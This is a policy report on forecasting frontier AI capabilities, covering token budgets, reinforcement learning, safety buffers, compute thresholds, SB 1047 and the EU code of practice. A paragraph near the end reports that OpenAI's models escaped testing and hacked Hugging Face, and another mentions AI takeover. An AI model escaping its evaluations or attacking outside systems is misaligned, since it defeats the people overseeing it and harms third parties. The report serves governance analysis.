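AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecaster who used the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current level of capability and how fast it was rising.

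Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. It also built a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Without AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on its shorter tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. The cap lets AISI compare models on one scale, but it understates what all of them can do.

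AISI found in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the attacker. The gains had not levelled off. On another set of its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Such gains are predictable within the measured range, but each further step takes twice as many tokens as the last.

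McFadyen and colleagues told models in the cyber tests when an attempt had succeeded. A real hacker would usually know this too, but someone trying to make a pathogen might wait weeks to learn whether a step had worked. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is missing or slow, so extra tokens may help less in biology than they did in its cyber tests.

Answer-time computation doesn't fully replace a better base model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much computation at answer time to perform equally well. It also finds that scores eventually level off as answer-time computation increases, and that models with more training score higher at any given amount of it.

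### Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or creates them

If the base model already had every ability that o1 later showed, a thorough enough test of it could have found them. Researchers have disagreed about this since April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

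The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model produce good reasoning more often but adds no new reasoning, and may even remove some.

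Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves in many. For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. It solves 2% of the problems with one attempt at each and over 99% with 256. Training raises the chance to 80% on 70% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model solves 56% with one attempt, but never more than 70%, however many attempts it gets.

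*OMEGA* (2025), a study of maths problems published two months later, mostly supports this view. Reinforcement learning greatly improved individual skills, but the models usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

Other experiments found exceptions. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on competition maths, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did. On logic puzzles, which pretraining text probably covers less well, both trained models solved problems that their base models could not. The paper also warns that pass@k depends on the settings used to generate the attempts.

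*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reported a striking counterexample. A model with 4 billion parameters couldn't fully solve any of a family of artificial programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The model may have had some ability beforehand, since 128 failures on a puzzle are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. But a tester who saw those failures would have had no reason to expect a perfect score.

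Much of the later work studies whether models learn to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The models went on to solve longer problems, including ones whose steps combined in ways they had not seen in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to handle chains of three to five problems if its earlier training had included chains of two. If its earlier training had included no chains, the model made no progress, even though it could solve the separate problems.

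The pattern may differ for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained agent that used tools to look up information increased its lead over its base model as both got more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw in maths. Training had made the agent better at using the information it retrieved, mostly by favouring strategies that the base model already used some of the time.

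That explanation may reconcile the two sides, through the same arithmetic that can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the result looks like a new ability to anyone who measures only whole tasks.

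This dispute matters for forecasting because it affects what a developer can learn before post-training begins. If reinforcement learning only reveals abilities, the developer can give the base model many attempts and treat the result as a ceiling for the finished system. This could work for short problems whose answers a program can check. But if reinforcement learning creates abilities, or makes weak ones reliable enough for long tasks, the base model's results don't set a ceiling, and the developer also has to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning. For agents, the evidence favours this second, more cautious assumption. Most of these experiments also used small public models and much less reinforcement learning than a frontier developer would, which is another reason not to rely on the ceiling.

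### Upgrades before and after release

OpenAI added o1's reasoning training before releasing the model, so it could test the result. A forecast from the base model's loss would have been wrong, but a test of the finished system could have corrected it before release. Developers can avoid this kind of surprise by testing after every substantial round of training and by including the tools the system will have.

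Users find other gains later, with new prompts, better scaffolding, larger budgets or their own fine-tuning. They need little money to do so. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, and note that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as the original training. For a model like GPT-4, that would be under $5,000. Falling prices also bring later gains, because a small group may eventually be able to afford a token budget that only a government can afford this year.

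A company that runs a model on its own computers keeps some control over these gains. It can limit tokens, refuse to fine-tune the model on dangerous material, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and the company loses all of these options. It can't delete the copies people have downloaded, and any technique discovered later will work on them.

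Other groups have improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5, a family of models whose weights Alibaba had published. Yue and colleagues tested several of these upgrades, and in one comparison the upgraded model initially led its base model by nearly 30%. Even if reinforcement learning could only bring out what a base model can already do, published models could still gain new abilities through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Yue and colleagues found that distillation does give a model new ways of reasoning. A published model can therefore improve after its release because somebody else has built a better one.

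By the time somebody upgrades an old model, defences may be stronger and newer models may already be more capable, so the upgrade may add little danger. But a developer who publishes a model's weights is relying on this and cannot reverse the decision if it proves wrong.

### How large a safety buffer should be

Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer to allow for improvements after release. The gains measured since then give some idea of the size.

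On Anthropic's index, o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o, o3 scored 22 more than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5. A developer who set the buffer at 4.7 points would have covered less than a third of the gain from GPT-4o to o1. Developers now do reasoning training before they test, so test results already include this gain. The figures are a guide to how much the next unexpected technique might add, though there may not be another gain as large.

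Developers can calculate the buffer for token budgets more specifically. Suppose a developer fears a model that can complete 14-hour cyberattacks, and tests with 2.5 million tokens. Going by AISI's results, the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches 2 hours, which leaves a sevenfold buffer. If better scaffolding might double the horizon again, the developer should act at 1 hour.

AISI estimated that horizons at the small budget had been doubling every 4.7 months, so a buffer of a factor of 7 corresponds to about 13 months. On a task where extra tokens don't help, as on HealthBench, the developer would have acted more than a year too early. It could avoid much of this by testing at a larger budget and checking whether the score is still rising, since the buffer would then have to cover only any gain the test missed.

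No measurement gives a reliable figure for the combined effect of several improvements. Two techniques that each improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute might together match a hundredfold increase, or much less if they help with the same problems. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a buffer based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

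The buffer also has to last until the developer can next correct it. A company that hosts its model can retest it every few months with the latest methods and restrict it if the score has risen too far. If the developer publishes the weights, the buffer has to cover whatever anyone discovers for as long as people keep copies.

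## The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds: training compute as a warning sign

A developer can choose a safety buffer only once it has a model to test. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York wanted to identify potentially dangerous models earlier, while companies were still planning them, so they chose training compute as the warning sign. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the two states, roughly 30 and 300 times the 3 × 10^23 or so operations used to train GPT-3.

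Each figure marks the size at which a training run begins to get special attention from a government, and neither is an estimate of the critical threshold.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A company has to reserve chips before a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use. Counting operations takes almost no effort, while testing a model for a dangerous ability can take weeks. Large runs are also hard to hide because they occupy thousands of chips and draw a lot of electricity.

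California wrote these advantages into its law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the law's definitions every year. In that review, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to work this out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text can estimate the compute with a rule of thumb:

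C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

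operations, just under the European line. The same model would cross the line at about 24 trillion tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, N is the number in use.

### The European rule

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the compute threshold stays fixed while the level of capability it is meant to indicate rises as those models improve.

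Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance.

The accounting firm EY (2025) explains that a developer can challenge the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it. Article 51 allows it to do so even for a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

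The European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, shows no change to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

### The American rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A federal export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used 10^26 to define the models it controlled, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule as well.

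California's SB 53, passed in 2025, kept the federal number. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so it has that status before the final count is known. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

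The California figure is unchanged in 2026, but the department's first recommendations on whether to update it are due by 1 January 2027.

New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. The act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version adopts California's definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that revenue, instead of compute, now determines whether a company is a large frontier developer. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which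 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations falls like this:

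| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed for a sixty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,400 |

The last column assumes chips that perform 10^15 operations a second and are busy 40% of the time. After about 15 months, a developer could match the original model without crossing even the European threshold. The run would also be easier to hide, since many more organisations have 1,400 chips than 50,000.

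The table may overstate what small developers can do, because some techniques improve training efficiency more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A sixfold gain at the largest scale could therefore be smaller for a developer with a tenth of the compute.

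On the other hand, algorithmic progress may have been faster than Ho and colleagues estimated. Calculating efficiency requires knowing how much compute each model used, which companies rarely publish. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, they attributed some progress to compute that actually came from better algorithms.

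Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but there is also pressure to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model as capable as today's 10^26 models, but rise as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the most advanced ones. California's review is supposed to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its threshold in line with the state of the art and mentions better algorithms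 and more efficient hardware, but it doesn't specify a direction.

If the most capable model were always among those trained with the most compute, a compute threshold that follows the frontier would be enough to flag the first system to cross the critical threshold. Lowering the compute threshold over time matters more for later models, as other developers learn to match the first system with less compute.

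### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his remark that many of them "used considerably less" and cites Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarifying that the figure includes post-training.

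A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California's definition, even if no other model is better. The disclosure doesn't exempt Anthropic from the law, because one model above that threshold is enough to make it a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, so it is unclear whether any were below the European threshold of 10^25.

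Nesov's estimates show how hard it is for an outsider to apply the threshold. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters on each token and were trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters. By the rule of thumb, that comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's post, he suggested about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7 × 10^25. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the American threshold, and he had no direct measurement to decide between them. An auditor with access to the company's records could easily find the actual figure.

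Even the number of operations is an imperfect guide to the size of a computing project. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. California's definition counts every operation equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic could cross the threshold with far less chip time, although the extra operations may not make the model more capable.

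backslashN drew a broader conclusion about international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let countries publish improvements in algorithms because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller and unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that recent improvements had cut the requirement to a third of that, which would still be about 10^26. If he is right, inspectors have some time left, though another year of sixfold gains would bring the figure below 2 × 10^25.

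### What the operation count leaves out

Improvements made after pretraining further weaken the link between compute and capability. California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a small amount can make a large difference. By Epoch AI's estimates, o1's extra training probably added less than 20% to its compute but improved its performance on science questions as much as a ninefold increase in compute would have. A model that had used 5 × 10^25 operations would reach 6 × 10^25 with 20% more. It would stay below the American threshold of 10^26, even if it performed like an ordinary model trained with several times that threshold.

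More compute doesn't guarantee a stronger model. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Distillation creates a different gap, because a small model distilled from a stronger one can have abilities that its own training compute would not have produced. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission also considers the original model's training compute when deciding whether a distilled version counts as general-purpose. But a company that distils a competitor's model through its public interface usually doesn't know that figure. California's definition mentions later changes to a model but not the compute used to train a separate teacher model.

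Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. MIRI estimates that by using about 25 times as much of this compute, a user could get results from a model trained with 10^25 operations that a regulator would expect only from one trained with 10^26.

### The case for compute as a first filter

People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses because they want to use the thresholds only as an initial filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to find potentially risky models that deserve a closer look. A company would notify the regulator, then assess the risks and test the model. The test results, not the operation count, would help determine which safeguards the model needs.

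*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute, but accepts it as a way to decide which models need more scrutiny. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly argues that compute is an easy if imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

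A filter like this can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose, to use invented figures, that assessing a model costs $2 million and catching a dangerous one prevents $10 billion in damage. An assessment is then worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 5,000. If 200 models are above the threshold and only two are dangerous, 99% of the alarms are false, but the assessments cost $400 million and prevent $20 billion in damage.

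The same reasoning favours a low threshold. If lowering it brought in 800 more models, only one of them dangerous, the extra assessments would cost 1.6 billion dollars and prevent another 10 billion dollars in damage. But small developers might struggle to pay, and a regulator might not have enough staff to read the results, which limits how low the threshold can go. The calculation also changes if crossing the threshold forces a company to stop training, because each false alarm then costs far more than an assessment.

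Compute can work as a filter without predicting what a model will be able to do, but nearly all the dangerous models have to fall above the line, because the law may not require anyone to test the rest. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a more serious problem for the 10^26 line than the hundreds of ordinary models above 10^25 are for the European one. The defence also depends on good testing afterwards, because a dangerous model above the line will still be missed if the tests can't detect the danger.

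### Proposals to replace or supplement it

Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls 10^25 an initial threshold. It recommends adding benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and possibly considering how a company will sell the model or how many people may use it. Benchmarks measure capability more directly than compute does, but they usually can't be run until there is a model to test, so a regulator relying on them would have less warning. Heim and Koessler also favour updating the compute figure and combining it with other measures.

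A regulator could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. This would keep the number of covered models manageable without a new law each year. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, and models that fell below the rising threshold would be no less dangerous than before.

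Revenue, which California and New York use to single out large developers, is easy to check and doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. It identifies companies that can afford extensive testing. But a new company with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had any revenue.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York has already copied the law's definition, so a mistake in the coming review could spread too.

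The review follows a serious incident in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53. Pho (2026) found in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. A threshold determines which models a law covers, but lawmakers still have to decide which events and stages of development the law should cover.

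California may now go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November 2026 for baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. If these become law, it would matter less where the compute threshold is set, because testing could begin during training and models below the threshold would also have to meet some standards.

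Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would measure a company's total compute instead of each model's. A company that stays below 10^26 on every run can still use an enormous amount of compute on experiments that improve its next model. Under their proposal, companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% for research on making AI more capable and 19% for serving customers. A limit on that research would move compute to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra year to set up stronger rules.

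## From SB 1047 to the EU code: rules that ask for a forecast before training

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine without anyone having to predict what those models will be able to do. SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of very large models to determine before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers dropped this requirement within five months, and neither California nor New York has since enacted anything like it.

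### The positive safety determination

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". It could make that determination only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a reasonable safety margin and allow for later changes to the model, such as extra training or new tools.

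A model had a hazardous capability if it would make certain harms much easier to cause: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, or threats of similar severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Developers therefore had to forecast what a model could do after such fine-tuning, as well as what it would readily do without it.

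Under the bill, one way to make this determination was to forecast that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a positive determination. This replaced a forecast of danger with a forecast of benchmark scores, which developers can sometimes make quite well. But it worked only for models weaker than an existing safe one, so a company training the most capable model in the world could not have used it.

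Developers had to certify a positive determination under penalty of perjury. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), a developer that made an honest mistake would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover developers that had relied on an unreasonable determination.

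A developer that couldn't make the determination could usually still train the model, but it had further duties. It had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down promptly, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety protocol naming the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability. After training, it had to run the tests and check again whether it could make the determination. The bill prohibited training only if there was still an unreasonable risk that somebody, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

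### Whether anyone could certify an untrained model

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. Developers would have to certify that a model was safe before training it, but they couldn't test whether it was safe until they had trained it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it couldn't, it could still go ahead under the extra duties. The committee expected most developers to be in that position.

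Wiener himself also assumed that forecasts would often fail. He told the committee that a model's average performance can be predicted from its training compute, but its performance on any single task is harder to predict, so nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without testing. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, supporters accordingly described the extra precautions as ones to take before training a model "self-assessed to be risky".

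Both sides therefore agreed that developers usually couldn't make this forecast for the models that mattered most. They disagreed about what a developer should do when it didn't know. Developers normally carry on until somebody finds a danger, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take precautions until they could show that there was none. This can work even if forecasting is poor, because a developer that can't forecast takes the precautions. But it depends on developers being honest about how little they know, since an overconfident one could save a lot of money by skipping the precautions. The threat of perjury charges was presumably meant to discourage such overconfidence.

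The coalition's objection applies better to the ban on training a model when an unreasonable risk remained. Developers couldn't avoid that ban by accepting more duties, and they had to judge before a model existed how dangerous it would be.

### From duty to exemption to veto

In April 2024 Wiener softened the clause. A marked-up draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaces "require" with "authorize" and renames the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". Developers could now claim the exemption if they thought they qualified, but they no longer had to consider whether they did. By June, they also no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, and needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't have one or come close.

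That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. In its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee found it confusing that developers should assess a model before training, "that is, before it exists". It also thought it made little sense to treat all models above a certain size as risky and then exempt some of them completely.

The committee's version required every developer of a covered model to put security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before training. After training, but before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor.

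This was safer in one respect, because a developer could no longer use a mistaken forecast to avoid its duties. But developers also no longer had to predict, before training, what a particular model would be able to do. The only remaining element of forecasting was the requirement that the protocol give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. A late version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, kept the shutdown capability and the protocol.

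Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he worried that rules for only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Senator Scott Wiener rejected this in a statement from his office, and added that voluntary commitments from the industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

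The clause on forecasting before training had already been removed from SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed the bill, so the veto didn't reject that idea. Newsom wanted more forecasting of a general kind. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an analysis of where frontier models and their risks were heading. Such an analysis can inform a law, but no individual developer faces consequences if it turns out to be wrong.

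### The European code

In July 2025 the European Union received the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which includes a duty to forecast. The AI Act already required developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The code sets out how they can show that they are doing so.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter must divide each of the main risks into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the company's model has not reached. For each risk with tiers, the company must then estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. It must also justify the estimate and explain its assumptions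 and uncertainties.

A probability distribution would be much more informative than a range such as "between one and four years", though either would satisfy the wording. Suppose a company gives a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 50% chance within a year. If it hasn't reached the tier after six months, those figures imply a 44% chance that it will in the next six. That is a good reason to have safeguards ready before starting a large run. A regulator could also later compare many such figures with what happened.

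Under the code, the estimate has limited consequences. If a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, then before proceeding it must take measures to keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for poor elicitation, improvements after the test, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company with a history of underestimating its models should therefore leave a wider margin, which gives it a reason to record its forecasts.

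Signatories must also run quick tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points, and can define them by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, or the tools and computation available to the model. They must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and another afterwards if certain conditions arise. Before release, they must tell the Commission's AI Office how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from it.

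SB 1047 would have made a developer consider a specific model before training it. The European estimate is about when a company will reach a given level, and the company doesn't have to make a new one for each training run. Such an estimate is easier to make honestly, because "perhaps next year" is an acceptable answer, but it is less useful for deciding whether to start a particular run.

Companies also choose their own tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must at least choose them in advance, so they can't relax their standards when a release is imminent. But a company could forecast its tiers perfectly without knowing how far any of them is from the critical threshold.

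Tiers can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* suggested a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The best models now seem to be past it, since the UK's AI Security Institute measured a 14-hour horizon with a large token budget. A company using that tier would have to define a higher one and start forecasting again.

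### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the forecasting duty. Meta refused to sign. It cited legal uncertainties and measures that it thought went far beyond the AI Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed reported on the first signatures.

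The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models that were already available in August 2025, these powers apply only from August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

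The European Commission (2025) concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, so it could ask one why its framework contains no estimate. Meta, which did not sign, can comply with the Act in other ways and doesn't have to provide an estimate in the code's form. In both cases, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and hold back its formal powers.

It is unclear whether any company has published a real estimate. METR's example has a section for estimates, but its developer is imaginary. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so estimates may exist that the public can't see. If they stay private, only the AI Office can check whether a company's forecasts come true. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared company frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and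 gave them a median score of only 18%.

### California and New York settle for disclosure

California returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, a much milder law. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that acting early on limited evidence may produce useless or unnecessary measures, but that it may be too late to act if lawmakers wait for better evidence and capabilities suddenly leap.

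SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information. According to Anthropic, one key requirement is that frontier developers publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's own framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, and sets capability tiers for each. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must send the state summaries of how they assess the risk from using models internally, and they normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

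Neither law requires a developer to forecast, before training a model, what it will be able to do, or to estimate when it will reach the next tier. A company may include forecasts in its framework. The rule on internal use could still help, because a model can do damage inside a company before its release, but by then the developer has a model to test and no longer needs a forecast.

### Safety buffers and testing intervals

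Before any of these rules existed, companies had planned to test their models at regular intervals instead of relying on a forecast. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models at least every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles the number of operations and makes each one twice as useful, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic also aimed for a safety buffer of six, so that its tests would give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of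 progress in fine-tuning.

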